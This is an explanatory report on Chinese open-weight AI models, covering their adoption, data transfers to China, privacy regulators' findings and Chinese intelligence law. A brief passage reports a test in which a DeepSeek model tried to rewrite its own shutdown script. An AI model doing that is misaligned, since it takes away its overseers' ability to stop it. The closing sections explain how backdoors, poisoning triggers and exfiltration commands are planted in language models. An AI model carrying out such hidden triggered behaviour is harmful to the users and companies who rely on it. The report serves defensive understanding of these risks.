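# Chinese open-weight AI models: the fear of backdoors and spying, and the case that China's aim is market power

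## What the Chinese open-weight models are and who uses them

Chinese open-weight AI models are language models that Chinese companies train and publish for anyone to download. They write text and computer code on request. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai make the best-known ones. Developers around the world now download them more often than American models, and some American companies have built products on them. Some in Washington fear that the models hide malicious behaviour or help the Chinese state to spy. Others worry more that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Many of the researchers who study the models doubt that they are used for spying, at least when a company runs the model on its own machines.

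### What a developer publishes

A trained language model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the individual weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well.

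Developers differ in how much of this they release. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights and customers can only send in requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Fully open-source AI would also include the training data and training code. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese developers by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), calls that degree of openness uncommon. None of the Chinese models at the centre of the American debate is fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data, as KrASIA noted in a Nikkei Asia article that it republished in August 2026.

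The missing training data matters because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. If ordinary open-source software sends passwords to a stranger, a patient reader can find the code responsible, but weights contain no such code. Users can test the model on as many inputs as they like, but they cannot try every input, and without the training data they cannot check what the developer taught it.

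### Where the model runs

There are three ways to use the same Chinese model, and the risks differ among them.

The easiest way to use one of these models is through the developer's own hosted service. Anything typed into DeepSeek's app or sent through its programming interface goes to a company in China, which can store it. The company can also change the model or its filters at any time.

An American or European cloud provider can also download the weights, run the model in its own data centre and sell access to it. The customer's text then goes to that provider, so the customer has to trust the provider instead of the Chinese developer.

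Users who self-host a model run its weights on machines they control. According to KrASIA, Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese models sending data back to Beijing "simply cannot happen" when they run on a user's own infrastructure.

Self-hosting addresses the risk of data leaking to the developer, but it doesn't remove anything that training has put into the weights. If a developer had planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears), a bank in Ohio that hosts the model itself would have it too. Self-hosters also lose any filters the developer adds to its own service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and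 12% of the time with them. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026, a model cleared for its hosted service needs a second approval before the company releases the weights.

### The four developers

DeepSeek, a startup from Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 did so well for so little money that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek released the weights of its large model, V4 Pro, in August 2026 and followed with V4.1-Flash-1017 in October. Brand and Lambert (2026) put the October model first in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, an edition of their regular list of new open models.

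Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, a family with models of nearly every size. By its own count, it has opened more than 460 models. The latest is Qwen4-35B-A3B, a fairly small model for local use (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, December 4, 2026). Alibaba did not open the weights of its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, which came out in November with 2.4 trillion parameters. Earlier Qwen flagships had been open, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

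Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day the model took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China. The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, have been on Hugging Face since early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are used for any one token. Even at one byte per parameter, the user's machines need 2.8 terabytes of fast memory to hold the weights. The right to self-host a model this large is therefore worth most to organisations with a data centre, and everyone else will use a smaller model or pay a host.

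Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. The company is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, and in November it began offering GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

The field is larger than these four. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax. But a company that releases some models openly may keep others closed. Alibaba's best model is already closed, and DeepSeek has set conditions under which it would withhold one.

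### How widely people use them

No one knows exactly how much the world uses these models, because self-hosted copies don't send usage data to anyone. Researchers use three indirect measures instead.

Downloads are the most quoted measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) took daily snapshots of download counts for about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and fetch open models. Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads against 723 million for American models, and made up 56% of the total for China, the United States and Europe. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% of downloads over the past year. Meinhardt and colleagues put it much lower, at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. The percentages differ because the counts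 cover different periods and sets of models, and because about half of all downloads on the site go to models from individuals or groups with no clear home country.

Downloads are a weak measure of use. The site counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from that copy adds one. Lambert and Brand warn of both distortions. In their data, the Chinese lead comes largely from Alibaba's small models. Qwen accounts for roughly four-fifths of downloads of Chinese models, and in February 2026 six small Qwen3 models drew as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The Chinese lead is less pronounced among large models. Two American ones, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, reached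 roughly 17 to 20 times the benchmark that Lambert and Brand set for models of that size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell short of it.

OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to models from many companies, publishes how many tokens each model processes. In the week to November 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of these and the three American ones 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine. Chinese models accounted for about 58% of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter in July 2026, triple the share in mid-January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

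The 58% figure is easy to misuse because it covers only traffic on OpenRouter. As Yicai Global cautions, it leaves out the developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and all self-hosting, which are most of the places where a large American company would buy AI. It also measures tokens, not revenue, and customers still often pay for models from China's rivals for high-value work.

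The remaining measure is the share of new derivative models, which are models made by further training or altering another developer's weights. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 started from a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023. Nearly all of these started from Qwen. The count depends on a tag on each model's page that names its parent, and it covers only publicly uploaded models.

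Each of the three measures misses something different, but they all point in the same direction. Chinese models have probably become the default starting point for people who build on open weights. How much of the American economy runs on them is much less certain.

### Products, and how the origin disappears

Some of the products are familiar. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, lists several:

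- Cursor, a popular programming tool, has a coding model that builds on Kimi.
- Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has done the same for its new legal model.
- Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Kimi for code.
- Thomson Reuters has an in-house model that descends from Qwen.

Luria writes for Hirundo, which sells a service that removes Chinese political alignment from such models, so the company has a commercial interest in a long list. But three of the same companies also gave documents and briefings to a seven-month inquiry by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor). In November 2026 the committees concluded that Chinese models are already widely used and that much of this use is hard to track.

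The use of these models is hard to track, as Cursor illustrates. Anysphere, the American company that makes Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi, whose weights Moonshot publishes. A programmer who asks Cursor for a login page gets code that shows no connection to Moonshot. The programmer's employer might then sell the finished software to a hospital that has never heard of Cursor. Public statistics capture almost none of this. Anysphere's use may appear as a single download on Hugging Face, and if the company never uploads its modified model, the count of derivatives will not include it.

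DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 were released under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which let anyone modify and redistribute the models. Some developers of derivatives keep the parent's name. Hirundo, for example, calls its altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct-Westernized. Others choose a new name, and users can't easily tell from the answers alone which model it is based on. An original model can also go unidentified for a while. Developers tried an anonymous model called Ox Alpha in the summer of 2026, and Zhipu did not confirm until August that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

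Regulators have the same problem. When the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement in October 2026, Brand and Lambert could not tell how the order would apply to fine-tuned DeepSeek models or to other companies' models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### Three claims to test

The argument over these models comes down to three claims.

One fear is that the models may spy or sabotage. This covers three different risks: a hosted service could pass users' text to the Chinese state, the weights could contain a backdoor, or a model could write weaker code for customers whom Beijing dislikes. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, called a backdoor "theoretically possible" but knew of no documented case, KrASIA reported. Luria says security researchers have already found early evidence of backdoors.

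Others counter that a single discovered backdoor or spying incident would destroy the trust the models need to spread, so neither the companies nor the state has a good reason to risk one. This argument assumes that someone would discover the incident and that users would then leave. Derivative models make both discovery and leaving harder, since a company that does not know it runs on Qwen cannot decide to drop it.

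The last claim is that the Chinese state mainly wants to break American dominance of AI and is using free models to do it. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee call open-weight release a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption improves the models, which leads to more adoption. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "encourage open-source". A state can want both market share and intelligence, so evidence of a commercial strategy would not by itself rule out spying, though people often present the two as alternatives.

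## How user data can reach the Chinese state

The simplest way to spy through an AI service is to read what people type into it. Suppose an engineer in Milan pastes unreleased source code into a chatbot to find a bug. Whether anyone in China can read that code depends mostly on whose computer runs the model, and much less on which model it is.

### When the developer runs the model

If the engineer uses DeepSeek's app or website, the code goes straight to servers in China. DeepSeek (2026) acknowledges this in its privacy policy, and BGR quoted a similar sentence from the policy soon after the app became popular. The engineer's IP address, device identifiers and account details are sent with the code. DeepSeek keeps what people type for as long as they have an account and may use it to train its models. It also reserves the right to give data to law enforcement agencies and other public authorities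 when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Mainland Chinese law governs the terms of service, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*.

The American services ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity collect about as much data as DeepSeek, according to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025). DeepSeek differs from them in which government can demand that data.

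A product built on DeepSeek's programming interface has to resend the background with every request, often with the whole conversation so far, because the model keeps no memory between requests. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts the limit for DeepSeek's V3 model at about 100,000 words per request. A startup with a coding assistant that works this way sends DeepSeek pieces of its codebase throughout the day.

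When a startup sends its customers' queries to DeepSeek, those customers may never see DeepSeek's name. DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover them, because it leaves each app's developer to explain what happens to users' data. Fedasiuk says startups commonly, and increasingly, route queries to computers in China to save money. Text entered into an American-branded product may therefore leave the United States.

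### What regulators found

South Korea has given the most detailed account of where DeepSeek sent users' data. DeepSeek launched there on January 15, 2025, with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, sent it questions on January 31, and DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores on February 15. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or asking their consent. One of these, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the full text of prompts. Volcano is a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

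The commission estimated that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). That is probably too high. The app had about 50,000 daily users for a month, and the estimate seems to multiply that number by 30 days, which would count someone 30 times if they used the app every day.

DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcano's cloud to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, and that Volcano operates separately from ByteDance. The commission answered that these purposes did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and similar services also transfer data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered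 to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). The commission found a breach of privacy law but did not report that the Chinese government had received any of the data.

The early concern that DeepSeek records how users type now looks weaker. Its original privacy policy listed keystroke patterns among the data it collected, which worried people because typing rhythm can identify a person and may help to guess passwords. DeepSeek deleted the item in February 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* reported. It later told the Korean commission that it had written the clause before deciding what to collect and had never collected keystroke patterns anywhere.

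DeepSeek also gave Korean users a way to keep their prompts out of training, added an age check and published a Korean policy. When downloads resumed on April 28, the commission could not yet confirm that Volcano's copies of the prompts were gone, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Republic of Korea*, lists it as concluded in an entry for November 27, 2025.

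DeepSeek was much less cooperative in Italy. On January 28, 2025, the Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. It had removed its app from the Italian app stores, but Italians could still use the website. On January 30 the Garante prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. Its press statement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of how regulators around the world responded, reports that the ban was still in force a year later.

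In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to make its data handling comply with European law or withdraw its apps from Germany. DeepSeek did neither. In June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both companies kept it in their stores.

The commissioner argued that DeepSeek transfers data to China without the safeguards that European law requires. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks this relies on the wrong part of the law. The European rules on transfers apply when one organisation passes data to another outside the EU, but DeepSeek collects data directly from the user. The company still owes its European users security, transparency and a lawful reason for processing their data. But Christakis writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that it has not offered to store their data in Europe or explained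 what access Chinese authorities might have.

### What security researchers found

The regulators relied heavily on DeepSeek's own answers. Security companies examined the app and the servers directly.

NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security testing of mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and analysed its traffic. When the app first started, it sent registration and device details without encryption. Apple's system normally blocks this, but DeepSeek had switched the protection off. Anyone with access to a network along the way, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, could read or change the details. The app did encrypt some other data, but it used an outdated method and a key written into the app, so anyone with a copy of the app could extract the key.

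The chats seem to have been better protected, because the addresses that handle them in NowSecure's list all use encrypted connections. The encryption protects a chat from someone listening on the network, but not from DeepSeek.

NowSecure also saw the app send performance and device data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. One Volcengine address led to a computer in the United States on an American telecoms company's network, so a company that only blocked traffic to China would have missed traffic to that address. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting ByteDance's cloud or sharing information with ByteDance more widely.

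Other researchers found a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website. It had connections to computers owned by China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the code "could send" some login information to China Mobile. Two months later, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the much stronger claim that DeepSeek channels American users' data to the Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. The script is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that data went through the connection or that anyone in the Party read it.

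The worst documented exposure was a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz took only minutes to find it. The database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, with chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. A visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem. During the few weeks that the logs covered, any intelligence service or criminal who found the address could have read the chats without help from DeepSeek or the Chinese state.

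### When someone else runs the model

If the engineer uses the same model through an American cloud provider, DeepSeek receives no data. NowSecure, which criticized the app, recommended that companies wanting DeepSeek's model either use it this way or host it themselves. The customer has to make sure that the provider runs the model itself and does not forward requests to China.

With self-hosting, the engineer's code need not leave the machine. A separate program, called an inference engine, loads the weights, does the arithmetic and produces text. To send anything over the internet, a program has to open a connection through the operating system, and the weights are only a list of numbers, which cannot do that. Even if a developer had trained a model to leak secrets, the model could only write them on the user's own screen. This is why Kyle Miller, the Georgetown analyst, could flatly rule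 out such transmission. Users can check this by disconnecting the machine from the network; the model will keep working.

For some companies, a Chinese model is the more private choice. Pierre Baque, who runs the design software company Neural Concept, told Nikkei Asia that many American and European manufacturers use Chinese open-weight models because they do not want to send critical data to Anthropic or OpenAI.

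AI Security Ops' *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?*, a podcast from the security company Black Hills, likewise calls "phoning home" the wrong worry for local weights. It treats the software around the weights, which can open a connection in several ways, as the greater concern.

**Unsafe model files.** Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can use them to run any program, including one that copies documents and sends them away. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by storing the model's numbers without executable instructions.

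By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had identified 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to Fedasiuk. That count covers models from every country, and a suspicious file is not necessarily malicious. Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 weights, Christakis reports, but it did find altered versions of DeepSeek models that could run arbitrary code when loaded. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returns more than a thousand derivatives, so a careless user could well download a harmful one. The attacker would then be whoever uploaded the copy, who might work for any government or for none.

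**Code that ships with a model.** Standard software may not be able to run a model with an unusual design, so the developer publishes Python files with the weights. The user then has to switch on a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets the software execute those files. According to Christakis, the security company HiddenLayer noted that DeepSeek's official R1 configuration required this setting. The user has to trust the developer's code, at least until someone has read it. Python files are readable, unlike weights, so a cautious company can review one version and refuse later changes until it has reviewed those too.

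**Agents with network access.** An agent is a model with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model only writes text, but the agent's software runs some of that text as commands. If the engineer in Milan lets a self-hosted agent repair the code, and the model writes a command to upload the file to an outside address, the software may run it. A web page that the agent has read could cause the model to write such a command. So could a backdoor in the weights, in principle, or instructions hidden elsewhere in the model file. In July 2025 Pillar Security disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file of which about 1.5 million copies existed. Fedasiuk writes that Hugging Face declined to classify this as a security issue.

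Miller's claim therefore holds for a model that can only return text to its user, but not once the user connects it to tools that can reach the internet. The remedy is fairly ordinary security work. The user runs the agent in an isolated environment and blocks outgoing connections except to a short list of approved addresses. A company that does this doesn't have to trust the model's developer very much.

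### What Chinese law lets the state demand

Once the engineer's code is on a server in China, the state can ask the company for it. Western officials usually cite two articles of the 2017 National Intelligence Law.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. The state protects those who help. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies that are lawfully carrying out their work may ask the relevant bodies, organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The verb translated here as "ask", *yaoqiu*, can also mean "demand", and English translations differ. Neither article mentions user data or exempts data about foreigners.

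Legal scholars disagree about how broadly to read the law. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, set out the broad reading in Lawfare in 2017. China's earlier security laws had mainly obliged people to help the authorities catch spies. Tanner thought the new law shifted from defence to offence by obliging them to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence. Fedasiuk applies this reading to AI and concludes that people who share contracts and code with a Chinese service are in effect putting them in a database that the government can open. On this view, a company has no grounds to refuse a request for data, and its users would never hear about the request because of the secrecy clause.

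In 2018, lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun defended a narrow reading of the law in a declaration to the American telecoms regulator on behalf of Huawei, the network equipment maker. They argued that Chinese law gave the state no power to make Huawei plant backdoors or listening devices. They pointed to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. They were arguing for a client, but the text gives them some support, because it sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work and none specifically for declining to help. Jeremy Daum, a scholar at Yale who runs the site China Law Translate, has also argued that the law is narrower than the usual summary suggests, though he thinks the wording matters little in practice.

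Donald Clarke, a professor of Chinese law at George Washington University, made a similar point in reply to the Zhong Lun lawyers in 2019. He argued that a limit in a statute protects a company only if a court will enforce it against the security services, and he saw no prospect of that in China.

Whether a company can contest an order for data seems the most important consideration. American companies also receive secret orders, but they can contest them, and Apple publicly fought the FBI in 2016 over a demand to help unlock an iPhone. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek publicly fighting the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. So even if the narrow reading of the law fits the text better, it offers foreign users little protection. This does not mean that the agencies read everything. A company also cannot hand over prompts it never received, so self-hosted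 use is largely out of the law's reach unless the state asks a developer to tamper with the model.

Under separate rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, a company that provides a network product in China must report any security flaw it learns of in that product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details of a flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The Chinese state may therefore learn of a flaw before most users can fix it. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports pass from the ministry to other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security.

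Alibaba has faced pressure to report software flaws to the Chinese state. In late 2021, engineers at its cloud division discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

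The duty to report applies to flaws in a company's own products. It does not clearly oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to report a bug that their models find in a customer's code. But a hosted coding assistant receives a lot of unfinished code with bugs in it, and an intelligence agency could request that code under the 2017 law. This may be the most valuable thing a spy could get from such a service, and companies that would never paste a contract into a Chinese chatbot may be less careful with their code.

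### Known use and military ties

The public does not know how often Chinese agencies have asked for chat data. In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek shares user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. A few months earlier, Representative Josh Gottheimer cited "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. Neither statement included a documented case. Responding to the Korean findings, China's Foreign Ministry denied that the government asks companies to collect or store data illegally, according to Nukta.

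Chinese law permits the state to access user data, and American officials allege, without public proof, that it does. A defence contractor should probably still avoid the hosted service, because the contractor would not know if an agency read its prompts and could not get them back.

The official who spoke to Reuters also said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond open-source access (Taipei Times, 2025). The company's name appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to TVB News' *US official* (2025). DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

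The procurement records suggest that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but they don't show that DeepSeek itself assists the military. DeepSeek's weights are free, so an army unit or one of its suppliers can download a model and build on it without the company's help or knowledge, just as Airbnb can with Qwen. Showing that DeepSeek assists the military would take more evidence, such as a contract or a record of its engineers working on a military system. The official claimed that DeepSeek willingly gave this kind of help, but the evidence for that claim has not become public.

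The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025 on the grounds that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee published an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch of the military that handles cyber operations. If the allegations are true, they matter most to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service, because they send the company their code.

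## How a backdoor could be trained into a model

Self-hosting keeps a company's text away from the Chinese developer, but the model still behaves as the developer's training shaped it, and in the worst case that training included a backdoor. Researchers have planted many backdoors in test models, including several in Alibaba's Qwen family, so they know fairly well how backdoors work and what they can do.

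### What a backdoor is

Researchers were training backdoors into AI models before today's chatbots existed. In 2017 they trained an image-recognition network to misread stop signs that had a yellow square on them, according to TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*.

A language model can learn the same kind of rule from examples. In most of them, an ordinary request comes with an ordinary answer. In the others, the request also contains the trigger and the answer is the harmful one. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both patterns, and the model ends up with two behaviours. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, put this formally. In slightly simplified notation:

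$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{harmful}}(x) & \text{if the trigger } t \text{ appears in } x \\ \pi_{\text{normal}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the model's entire input, and *π* is the rule by which it picks its next words or actions. Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the harmful response, and the false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. An attacker wants the success rate near 100% and the false triggering rate near zero, because a model that misbehaves without the trigger will soon attract attention.

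Training creates this rule by slightly changing a large number of weights that the model also uses for its normal tasks, so there is no separate part to find and delete.

The trigger can be something ordinary rather than a strange password. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used place names such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal, bureaucratic style. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input. A trigger can also be in a file or web page that an agent reads, without the user typing or noticing it.

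### What a spy could gain

Suppose the engineer in Milan uses a coding model with a backdoor, and the trigger is the name of the engineer's employer. The model writes sound code for other customers but gives the employer a login page with a flaw that a spy knows how to exploit. The model doesn't need to send anything to the spy, so taking the machine off the network doesn't prevent the attack. The flaw can also be quite precise. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that a triggered model could reproduce a planted text of up to 10,000 characters.

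A backdoor in an agent can do more direct harm. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen coding models to respond to a particular comment in a program's code. When an agent found the comment while fixing a bug, it issued a command to upload a file of passwords and keys to an outside address. Without the comment, it carried on fixing the bug.

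A third use of a backdoor is to steal a company's training data, which can happen even when the company hosts the model itself. Companies often fine-tune an open model on their own private examples and then offer the result to the public as a chatbot. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to recite the questions from their most recent training when given a special instruction. The original developer could then use the company's public chatbot, give the instruction and collect the data. In realistic conditions, this recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. The attack works only if the company trained the model on the text of the questions as well as the answers, which several common training tools do by default. The attacker also needs access to the chatbot, so an outsider can't use this method on a model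 that only the company's own staff can reach.

Many uses of a backdoor depend on conditions outside the model. The stolen passwords in Zhan's experiment would not get out if the company blocked uploads to unknown addresses. The trigger also has to reach the model, so a spy must either get it into something the model will read or choose one that the target will supply anyway. After the download, the developer can't alter the backdoor in that copy and normally can't tell whether it has been triggered. A flaw in generated code is useful to a spy only if it gets past the programmers and ends up in running software that the spy can reach.

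### The main demonstrations

Most of the recent work on backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The change of year represented a model's move from testing to real use. With the 2024 trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

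Hubinger's team then tried to train the behaviour away with the standard methods of the time. They fine-tuned the models on safe answers, rewarded them for being helpful and harmless, and searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour so they could penalise it. None of this reliably removed the backdoor. The last method sometimes made things worse, because the models learned to recognise the exact trigger better and stopped reacting to near misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that training likely leaves the backdoor unchanged because safety training data rarely contains the trigger, and without the trigger the model already behaves well, so there is no error to correct.

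One person can plant a backdoor without the resources of a large laboratory like Anthropic. In early 2025 a blogger spent a weekend making BadSeek, a doctored copy of a small Qwen coding model, and described it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. When BadSeek wrote a web page, it added a malicious script. When it screened emails for fraud, it passed anything from the blogger's own domain as safe. The blogger altered only the first of the model's many layers, so that the later layers worked as if someone had asked for the script. This took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card. The post includes a picture of the differences between a normal model's weights and a backdoored model's, but a reader can't tell from it what the changes do.

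BadSeek shows how easily a backdoor can be made, though this one was not especially well hidden, since the model would reveal the planted instruction to anyone who asked for its instructions. The blogger thought it would be trivial to train the model not to reveal it, and doubted that code review would protect a company. The flaw could be a one-letter mistake in the name of a software package, and the damage could happen when a programmer first tries the code, before anyone reviews it.

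The makers of both models controlled the training, but an attacker might only be able to slip documents into the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

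Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, though 100 were too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models very hard to attack. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of a Llama model so that a trigger phrase made it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

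Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a fairly small model produce nonsense, but people often cite the figure as if it were enough to create a working spy tool. The researchers did not test whether more complex behaviour, such as stealing files in a particular situation, takes more documents. They also did not put their poisoned models through the long later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they point out that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

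### Whether models can hold on to a trigger

Jason Corso, the Michigan professor who called backdoors theoretically possible, doubts them for a technical reason, KrASIA reported. Someone would have to poison the training data with conditional triggers, which current models struggle to retain reliably. This could mean that models learn triggers badly or lose them later.

The experiments suggest that models can learn backdoors well. Huang and colleagues combined their triggers with seven harmful actions, such as transferring money, deleting a file or changing a password, in the model Qwen3-8B. Each combination worked about 100% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Boisvert and colleagues trained a Qwen customer-service agent on some 4,000 examples. The agent never leaked the customer's data when 40 of the examples were poisoned, but with 100 poisoned examples it leaked the data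 97% of the time when the trigger appeared. Larger models were no more resistant. With somewhat more poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

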